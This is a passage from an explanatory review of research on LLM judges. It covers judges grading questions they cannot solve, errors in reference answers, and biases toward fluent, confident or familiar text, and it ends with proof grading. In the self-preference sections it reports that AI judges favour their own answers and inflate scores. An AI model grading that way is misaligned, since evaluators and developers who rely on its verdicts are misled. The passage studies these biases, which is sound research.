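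Giving a judge its own answer as the reference helped when that answer was right. When it was wrong, kappa fell for four of the five judges and stayed the same for Phi-4, though most of the drops were within the margin of error. A human reference helped most when the judge didn't have the correct answer, raising GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83.

Single grading was harder. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest. So being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee good grading. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case where GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. Strict marking probably also contributed to GPT-4o's low kappa, since a judge had to notice a bad step even when the final answer was right.

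Some of the pairwise gap may come from judges preferring their own answers. The study's answers included the judge's own, which were all correct in one group of questions and all wrong in the other. A judge that always favoured its own answers would look better on the questions it could answer, even if it never checked anything. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers. They don't report the kappas without the judge's own answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap this preference explains.

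The judges are also old. A current model could probably answer many more of these questions, leaving fewer that it can't judge. I still expect the same problem on questions that are hard for current models, but this study can't show that.

### How a wrong answer about a lease could pass

One of the finance questions shows why the judge's own knowledge matters. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for her salesforce for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question asks how the lease affects her financial statements for the year to 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

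IFRS 16 permits a simplified treatment for low-value items such as telephones. Abigail can charge the lease as an expense, but she has to spread the cost over the lease period, whenever the payments happen to fall. The reference answer works like this:

- The payments total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year.
- The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875.
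- Abigail has paid only $3,000, so she also records an accrual (a cost she has incurred but not yet paid) of 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875.

Here is an invented wrong answer: "Telephones are low-value assets, so Abigail can use the simplified treatment in IFRS 16. She recognises no right-of-use asset or lease liability and charges the lease payments to profit or loss. The only payment in the period is the initial $3,000, so her 2023 accounts show a lease expense of $3,000. The remaining $18,000 falls in 2024 and 2025."

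The answer correctly names the exemption, explains what it does, and adds up the payments. Its mistake is to treat the payment as the expense, which makes Abigail's 2023 profit $4,875 too high. The answer is internally consistent, so a judge can't find the error by checking for contradictions alone.

To reject the $3,000 answer, the judge has to apply the rule that the cost belongs to the period in which Abigail uses the phones. If it can do that, it could probably have answered the question itself. A judge that would also have booked $3,000 has no basis for rejecting the answer. When the prompt includes the reference answer of $7,875, the judge only has to check whether the two figures match.

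### When the reference is wrong

The reference has to be correct for this to work. Krumdick and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt across all the judges, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
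| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human ones, so it doesn't seem to matter much who writes the reference. Irrelevant references did no harm, but wrong ones made judges reject many correct answers. The wrong references were human answers that people had edited to reach a different conclusion in the same style.

That is partly because the prompt told the judges that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o sometimes ignored this instruction. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer. The researchers saw this several times with GPT-4o but never with the other judges.

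References can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for mathematics and reasoning were faulty. Some reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, and others gave the wrong answer. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 made a sign error, got an area of 0, and wrote that the points did not form a triangle. A judge that graded against this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

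The human references also contain small errors. In a printed example about a loan, the appraised value is $550,750,000 in the question but $550,744,248.99 in one part of the reference answer. The answer also gives 33.24% for a division that comes to 33.26%. Neither error changes the rounded result. However, the human graders were told to treat the reference as correct even if they found an error in it. The high kappas with a human reference therefore partly measure agreement with the reference, which can be wrong.

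### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

Each pair of answers in JudgeBench comes from a single model, so a judge cannot favour its own answer over another model's. Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions and compared each model's accuracy as a solver with its accuracy as a judge.

| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging | Overall: solving | Overall: judging |
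|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

(The paper gives Llama's solving score in mathematics as 63.27%, which is impossible with 56 questions. It seems to have swapped Llama's mathematics and reasoning scores, and the table here corrects this.)

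The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the comparison covers only four models, and the two scores aren't on the same scale. A judge sees two answers in both orders and has to pick the right one each time, while a solver may face ten options or have to write a working program. The prompt also had the judge write its own answer first, which makes judging depend on solving.

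In mathematics, all four models judged more problems correctly than they solved. The difference was 15 problems for Gemini, nine for GPT-4o, three for Claude and one for Llama. This fits the intuition that checking is easier than solving, since a judge can look for the point where two solutions diverge and work out which one is right.

In coding, all four did worse as judges, by 14 to 38 points. A program can look sensible and still fail on one unusual input, and that failure may be hard to spot by reading the code. This weakness didn't last, since o3-mini got a perfect coding score at high effort.

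Skywork's small reward model appears to be a better counterexample. It is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and picked the correct answer in 62.3% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B used as a judge. Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that a specialised checker built from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

But that 21-point gap is misleading. A reward model scores each answer separately, so random scores would get 50%, while the Llama judge was scored under the both-orders rule, where guessing gets 25%. If all of Llama's failures were contradictions, about 70% of its single verdicts were right, which would beat the reward model.

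Skywork also trained an ordinary judge from the same 8B model, and it scored 53.4% under the both-orders rule. So training probably helps, though some of the gain may just be greater consistency. On the pairs from Krumdick and colleagues, five leading reward models had kappas of only 0.24 to 0.44.

### Is the link really that strong?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, argue that solving and judging are only weakly related. They had 11 judges grade single answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. At first the link looked enormous. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on questions it could answer and 33 on the others. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.)

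Much of this gap comes from the answers rather than the judge. When Llama 405B fails a question, the weaker models usually fail it too, so few of the answers are correct. The judges were also too lenient, and the share of MMLU-Pro answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points too high. A lenient judge gets a high F1 score when most answers are correct and a low one when most are wrong, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

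To correct for this, the researchers recorded three things for each question: whether the judge could answer it (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the candidate answer was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which removes the part that A can explain:

r(GJ|A) = (r(GJ) − r(GA) × r(JA)) / √((1 − r(GA)²) × (1 − r(JA)²))

The result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is largely independent of its ability to produce them.

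I think that goes too far, because a correlation that looks small can reflect a big practical difference when both variables are yes or no. Suppose a judge can answer 75% of the questions and 80% of its verdicts are right. If we ignore the correction for A, a correlation of 0.28 would mean that about 86% of its verdicts are right on questions it can answer, and only 61% on the others.

The other datasets are also less informative. The judges could answer nearly all the school mathematics questions, so there were few failures to study, and the creative writing questions have no correct answer. When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. But this mostly makes a judge's verdicts depend on its own answers, including the wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, these references improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the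 questions.

### Missing knowledge or hard questions?

A question might be hard both to answer and to judge, without one causing the other. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how differences in difficulty can make even a useless judge look good. Imagine an easy question with nine correct answers and one wrong one, and a hard question with one correct answer and nine wrong ones. Without reading the answers, a judge gives all those to the easy question the same high score and all those to the hard question the same low score. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random from the whole set, the correct one scores higher 90% of the time, counting ties as half. If we compare only answers to the same question, the figure drops to 50%.

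This effect seems to show up in the finance study. In single grading without a reference, Yi's kappa was 0.23 on questions it could answer and 0.18 on the others, but 0.38 when Krumdick and colleagues pooled the two groups. The pooled figure can exceed both only because Yi accepted more answers in the group where more answers were correct. The pairwise results don't have this problem, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

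Still, wrong answers to hard questions may contain subtler mistakes, which could fool even a judge that knows the answer. Human references raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.53 on questions it couldn't answer and by only 0.14 on the others, with the questions and candidate answers unchanged. Llama 3.3 70B did almost equally well on both groups when it had a human reference. This suggests the judges failed mainly because they lacked the correct answer, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because a reference also makes subtle mistakes easier to spot.

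In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both solvers and judges on over 4,000 problems, and rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were much better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. So difficulty can't be the whole explanation, although stronger models may also be more careful in general.

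On hard problems, the link between solving and judging mostly disappeared. In mathematics, the judges levelled off at about 65% balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on correct and wrong answers. In the other subjects, better solvers were hardly better judges.

Harder problems mainly led judges to reject correct answers. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the candidate answer, so when their own solution was wrong, they could reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This is one way that difficulty and missing knowledge work together, so they may not be rival explanations.

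### Knowing part of the answer

A model can know something about an answer it can't produce, just as most people can recognise names they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. During training, the models learned to tell true from false statements of a fact before they could state it. When later training on other subjects made them forget, they lost the ability to state the fact before they lost the ability to tell true from false statements of it.

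The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked about old share prices and basketball scores. For some years, the models could recognise the correct figure but not produce it. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes judge an answer it couldn't have given. But the models only had to tell a single fact from one wrong alternative, which is much easier than finding a mistake in a page of accounting.

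A model may also accept an answer it would no longer give. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models switched to giving the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A judge with this problem might pass an answer that quotes last year's tax rate, even though the judge would give the current rate if asked.

Partial knowledge may also explain a result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). A large model compared two revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed a known fault. The large model chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault unaided. When it needed a user's feedback to fix it, it still chose correctly 72.2% of the time, well above chance.

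Chen and colleagues model a judge that solves the question and accepts any answer that matches its own. If the judge solves a share c of the questions, it accepts that share of correct answers. If each question has k possible answers and the judge's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts (1 − c)/(k − 1) of wrong answers. With four options and c at 40%, it would accept 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It does much worse when it shares the candidate's mistake, because the wrong answer then matches its own.

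Models often make the same mistakes, which leads judges to accept more wrong answers. If a judge matches the candidate's mistake 40% of the time, it accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts are worthless. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's work resembled their own, so choosing a judge from a different model family helps.

Even a judge from another model family can struggle to spot a strong solver's mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips that a judge can notice without solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues found fewer such slips in stronger models' work, where an early mistake could lead to a well-organised, consistent solution that was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

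## Why can a fluent but wrong answer win a comparison?

Fluent wrong answers probably win mainly because a judge that can't tell which of two answers is correct still has to pick one, and it can always compare how well they are written. The best evidence comes from experiments that change an answer's wording but not its content. In one, adding a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" to correct answers led a small judge model to prefer the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own writing, but this explains less. Human raters also mistake fluent errors for correct answers, and judges learn partly from human ratings.

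### Style and the overall verdict

Psychologists call it "substitution" when people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. A judge might do something similar by picking the better-looking proof when it can't tell which is valid.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked for this in Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular 500-question test in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt to ask the judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without telling it how to weigh these five. The table shows how closely each one tracked the overall score, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

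| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlations appear to compare whole models, not individual answers, and a better model tends to be better at most things, which is probably why correctness also correlates closely with the overall score. The same judge also gave both the style and overall scores, so if it rated an answer highly for any reason, it might have raised the style score too. A correlation of 0.999 suggests that the judges barely distinguished better style from a better answer, but it doesn't show which judgment influenced the other.

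A second experiment avoids this problem by altering the answers. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of answers from their top-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of the small Llama 3 8B. For one set, they changed an important fact in every answer by hand, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers for the other three sets, with instructions to keep all the factual claims. It also served as the judge.

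| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating | 96% |

So the model kept 87% of its score with a planted error in every answer, but only 4% when it was rude.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence while a planted error may change one word. Making an answer as short as possible probably also removes useful explanation. Still, a false claim about an important fact should lower the score by much more than 13% if the judge is meant to check facts.

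The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini failed to detect the errors or detected them but gave them little weight. A more knowledgeable judge should do better if the problem is detection, but if the problem is weighting, more knowledge won't help and the judge needs different instructions.

### Backing the better mathematician

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so they allow a more direct test. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight models solve school and competition problems and then judge pairs of solutions. For each pair, the judge had to decide whether the first solution was correct, the second, both or neither.

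The most useful cases pair a correct solution with a wrong one. Judges did well on these when the stronger model wrote the correct solution, and very badly when the weaker model did. The difference between the two models' test scores accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, including the most extreme. AQUA-RAT and GSM8K are sets of word problems, and MATH has competition problems.

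| Correct solution | Wrong solution | Test | Judge's accuracy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | 62.5% | 64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

Picking one of the four verdicts at random would be right 25% of the time, so the judge did worse than chance in the last three rows. (It didn't necessarily choose the wrong solution each time, since calling both correct also counted as a mistake.)

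Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts without doing any mathematics. Some used the words in the two solutions, and others used only the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers predicted 69% to 76% of the four largest judges' verdicts.

These judges called both solutions correct 50% to 55% of the time, so a classifier that always predicted "both correct" would match about half of the verdicts. The linguistic features added only 15 to 25 points. Some of that gain may not come from style. Competition problems use different words from school problems, and judges are more likely to call both solutions correct when the problem is easy, so the classifiers may have been detecting difficulty. Each problem also appeared with 36 pairings of models, so the classifiers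 may have learned to recognise particular problems.

Shared mistakes could also explain why the judges backed the stronger model. In the last row of the table, Llama 3.1 70B was judging its own wrong solutions, so it may well have made the same mistakes again as the judge. Problems that one strong model gets wrong also tend to be hard for others. The study shows that judges often fail when a weak model is right and a strong one is wrong, but it doesn't show that good writing is the reason.

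Favoring the stronger model is also a sensible strategy. Llama 3.1 70B solved 47% of the competition problems and Gemma 2 2B solved 7%. Cases where only Llama was right were about 20 times as common as cases where only Gemma was, based on these scores and the number of cases in the table. A judge that did no mathematics and always chose the solution that looked like Llama's would be right in about 95% of the cases where only one was correct. This strategy works well for finding the better model, which nearly all the judges in the study could do, but it can't catch that model's mistakes.

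### Does familiar text win?

Another proposal is that judges prefer text that they could have written themselves. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is according to a given model. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | everything before it))

Low perplexity means that a text is familiar to the model. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if each probability is one tenth, it is 10. A model's own answers usually have lower perplexity for that model than other models' answers do.

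AI judges often favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. They took the 52-point difference as the size of GPT-4's self-preference.

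In the same data, however, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of the pairs, and the voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88%. GPT-4 only slightly overestimated how often it won, but it was bad at spotting the few pairs it lost. A judge with no bias toward its own answers would get similar figures if it expected GPT-4 to win and couldn't tell when GPT-4 had lost.

To test whether familiarity was the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six older open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested. For most judges, having written the answer themselves made little difference. This suggests that judges prefer familiar text and that their own text is simply the most familiar.

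If that is right, a common misconception written in standard textbook phrasing could beat a correct answer written awkwardly. But the study compared judges with voters and did not check which answers were correct, so it can't show that this happens. Its perplexity analysis also left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

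Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, ran a harder test of the idea, using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each judge saw a question with one correct and one wrong option, sometimes in two different languages, and instructions to ignore the language. Most judges still favoured English options when the question was in English.

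Most models know English best, so familiarity might explain this preference. If so, language should stop mattering once two options are equally familiar. The team used perplexity to measure familiarity, counting only the words that carried the answer after fitting each option into the judge's usual way of replying. In the English and Chinese comparisons plotted for one multilingual judge, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English option over a Chinese one than over another English one.

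The researchers then predicted the judge's preference first from perplexity alone, then from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction most for Yoruba and other languages with little text online, and much less for Chinese.

These results rule out perplexity as the only cause of language bias, but they may understate its role. Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out that noise in their perplexity figures would make language look more important than it is. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because models split words in less common languages into more tokens. And the options were much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

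*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that familiarity with the text does not fully explain why AI judges favour their own answers. The study compared only the answers most familiar to each judge. On programming tasks, judges still favoured their own answers, with a self-preference ratio of 1.48, where 1 would mean no preference. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03, so familiarity may explain most of the effect there.

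*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) kept the text the same and changed the author named on its label. In one comparison, the judges' own texts averaged 5.16 when labeled accurately and 4.60 when credited to another model. Familiar wording can't explain that difference, because the text was the same. It may still give a wrong answer some advantage, but the evidence for that is indirect.

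### "I'm not sure, but…"

Tone is easier to test because researchers can make an answer sound more or less certain without changing its facts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER, in which GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "with a high degree of certainty" to existing answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

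One part of EMBER has 823 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct one, averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong assertive | Correct plain, wrong assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 93.9% |
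| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 84.1% |

Hedging the correct answer made every judge less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only five points, but Llama 3 8B's fell by 30, and it then chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Surprisingly, all five judges were less likely to choose a wrong answer when it claimed to be certain than when it was plain. So a wrong answer does best when it states its claims flatly, without commenting on its own reliability. Awkward wording may explain part of the drop for answers that claimed certainty, since one of the edited answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

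In the other part of EMBER, the judge graded single answers to trivia questions against a reference answer, so hedging should not have affected the grade. But GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and only 73.7% when they were hedged. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

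Substitution doesn't explain this well, because the judge was given the correct answer and didn't need to rely on tone. Perhaps it treated some hedges as refusals to answer. One of the phrases in the test was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict examiner might also mark down.

Hedges can be useful evidence when a judge has nothing better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge their own answers, and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Suppose a judge sees one of each and knows only that exactly one is correct. If the two error rates apply independently, the unhedged answer is correct about 73% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because models may hedge more on hard questions, whereas both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

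EMBER deliberately breaks the link between tone and correctness by adding hedges to both correct and wrong answers. It therefore measures how much a judge relies on tone, not how often tone misleads the judge in normal use. Tone is a poor way to find errors in any case, since 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

The preference for unhedged answers also appears in a test of job interview answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored hedged and confident answers, and all seven gave the confident ones higher scores on average. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, 3.74 to 2.44. This test controls for content less well than EMBER. For example, one confident answer about measuring the efficiency of algorithms mentions a practical use that the hedged version leaves out. An employer might also reasonably want a candidate to sound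 confident.

The EMBER judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were mostly less affected by tone than the smaller ones. Current judges may well be less sensitive to it. However, a developer who wants models to express uncertainty should check a judge's sensitivity to tone before using it to compare them, because the judge could give the more honest model a lower score for expressing uncertainty.

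### People do it too

When people have the correct answer in front of them, the tone of a response hardly affects how accurately they grade it. In a small experiment with EMBER, nine people graded trivia answers using a reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and assertive answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones.

Without a reference, people are much easier to fool. In *Style Over Substance*, one of the first papers on this problem in chatbot evaluation, Wu and Aji (2023) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers that had been given deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

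In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT, and the researchers were at first impressed too. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but had gained little factual accuracy.

Developers use human preferences like these to train chatbots and reward models, so a judge could learn the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs in which the correct answer is clumsy and the wrong one is polished. If they can check the facts in 40 pairs and go by the writing in the rest, they will prefer the wrong answer 60 times. A model trained to predict their choices will then do best by picking the polished wrong answer in such pairs, even if it had no bias towards style before training.

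This explanation can't be complete. When given a reference answer, people ignored hedges but GPT-4o did not. Wataoka and colleagues also found that most AI judges favoured familiar text more strongly than human voters did. Either training on human ratings exaggerates the human preference, or some of the judges' preference comes from elsewhere, such as the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers.

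Wu and Aji suggested rating accuracy, language and other qualities separately instead of giving one overall score. In their tests, this made LLM judges considerably better, especially at assessing factual accuracy. The judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* also rated correctness separately, but they then gave an overall verdict that followed style. Separate ratings presumably help most when the evaluator uses the correctness rating directly instead of relying on the judge's overall verdict.

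### What judges see and what they value

A judge might choose a fluent wrong answer because it gives too much weight to style, or because it can't detect the error. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer the best evidence on which is more common. They had 21 judges choose the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. They also separately asked each judge which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as verbosity, warmth and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question with the answers in both orders and kept only the readings that stayed the same.

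They then compared the judges with each other. The table shows how often two judges agreed on which answer had more of an attribute, both when they had chosen the same winner and when they had chosen different ones. The last column covers only the cases with different winners, and shows how often both judges made a definite choice on the attribute and kept it when the order of the answers was reversed.

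| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Both made a definite choice, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Level of detail | 94.4% | 92.5% | 44.1% |
| Formatting | 85.5% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |

When two judges disagreed about the winner, they still nearly always agreed on which answer was longer. They agreed much less often on which was correct, where the rate expected by chance was 50%. Both judges made a definite choice on correctness in only about a tenth of these cases, perhaps because many pairs had no single right answer or contained two equally correct ones. Judges did not contradict themselves more on correctness than on length. Among 19 of them, readings stayed the same in both answer orders 81% of the time for correctness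 and 76% for length.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's verdicts. On a scale where the average attribute scores 1, the correctness of the final answer scored 3.9, verbosity 0.8 and formatting 0.4. This seems to contradict the claim that style outweighs substance. But the scores somewhat understate the influence of style, because verbosity, detail, depth and elaboration overlap and share their influence. The weights also varied by judge. Formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and empathy outweighed correctness for Gemma 3 27B.

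Still, most judges seem to choose the answer they rate as correct, but nobody verified those ratings. A fluent answer may win because its fluency leads the judge to rate it as correct. This would also fit the results from *Style Outweighs Substance*, because a judge that misses a planted error has no basis for taking off marks.

It is uncertain whether a judge chooses an answer because it rates the answer correct, or prefers the answer first and then rates it correct. Either would make judges who disagree about the winner also disagree about correctness. Asking about each attribute separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the judge compares the same two answers each time.

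### When is a preference for style a bias?

The 17 datasets in *JudgeProfile* have reference labels that mark the better answer. In some datasets the labels are human preferences, and in others they come from an AI judge or the marking rules of a test. Cao and colleagues checked how often the answer with more of a given attribute was also the one labeled better. The answer that judges considered more correct matched the label more often than chance in all 17 datasets.

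Style matched the label much less consistently. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in a dataset called Nectar, but only 27% of the time in one called PPE Best-of-K. Choosing the more concise answer matched it 34% and 78% of the time, respectively. A judge with the same preference for long answers on both datasets would look accurate on Nectar and badly biased on PPE Best-of-K.

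The labels help explain the difference. Nectar's labels come from AI preferences, so long answers may win there because the labelling AI favors length. A new judge that agrees with these labels could just be repeating that bias. PPE Best-of-K's labels come from a benchmark's own criteria. Longer answers may have lost there because models write more when they struggle with a problem, but the study didn't test this.

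Changing how much weight a judge's attribute readings carry can therefore fit it to a particular dataset. Cao and colleagues did this for all 21 judges without retraining any of them, and average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of this improvement came from RM-Bench, a dataset containing pairs in which the better answer was plain and the worse one was long and heavily formatted. After the adjustment, several judges agreed with its labels almost perfectly, because style alone was enough to identify the better answer. A judge could do well on those pairs by always picking the plainer answer, without checking any facts.

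Not every preference for style is a bias. If two answers are both correct, it is reasonable to prefer the clearer one, and someone who wants a detailed explanation should prefer the longer one. The preference becomes a bias when the judge's task is to decide which answer is correct and a change of wording alone changes its verdict. EMBER tests for this bias, and the judges it tested had it to very different degrees.

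A fair test needs equal numbers of pairs in which the correct answer is more fluent and pairs in which it is less fluent, with separate results for each. A dataset made up mostly of either kind can't reveal the problem. If a judge gets 95% right when the correct answer is more fluent and 60% when it is less fluent, the average of 78% hides that fluency is deciding many of its verdicts.

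## How well do judges grade mathematical proofs, medical advice and legal analysis?

Most of the tests so far used questions with an answer key. Proofs, medical advice and legal opinions rarely have one, so researchers usually check a judge's grades against an expert's. Most LLM judges pass too many flawed proofs. On health advice, GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with professionals. In law, one LLM judge was too strict, and others gave marks that fell between those of human examiners, who sometimes disagreed sharply.

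### What a mathematician checks

A proof question usually states the conclusion, so reaching it earns no credit by itself. A mathematician checks that each step follows from the ones before it. A general reader can follow the whole argument without noticing a step that uses a familiar rule where it doesn't apply.

In an invented example, the task is to prove that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n. The proof reads: "Since n² = n × n, 6 divides the product n × n. A number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Both factors are n, so 6 divides n." The conclusion is true and the argument is tidy, but the second sentence is false, since 6 divides 3 × 4 = 12 but divides neither 3 nor 4. The rule holds only for prime numbers, so a valid proof would apply it to 2 and 3 separately. The rest of the proof is fine, so a judge that misses this error has no other reason to reject it.

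### Early proof judges were too generous

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early study, tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six problems that all require full proofs. Few scored above 5%. The researchers also tried to automate the grading by giving a judge the grading scheme and a correct solution, but this failed.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges on proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.25 meant a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 meant only a weakness in presentation. The LLM judges then marked the same proofs, using rubrics that the experts had refined.

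Four of the judges were clearly too generous, inflating mean scores by up to 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.5), 0.20 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.30 (Qwen 2.5 Max) and 0.36 (Llama 4 Maverick). Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of the ones they failed.

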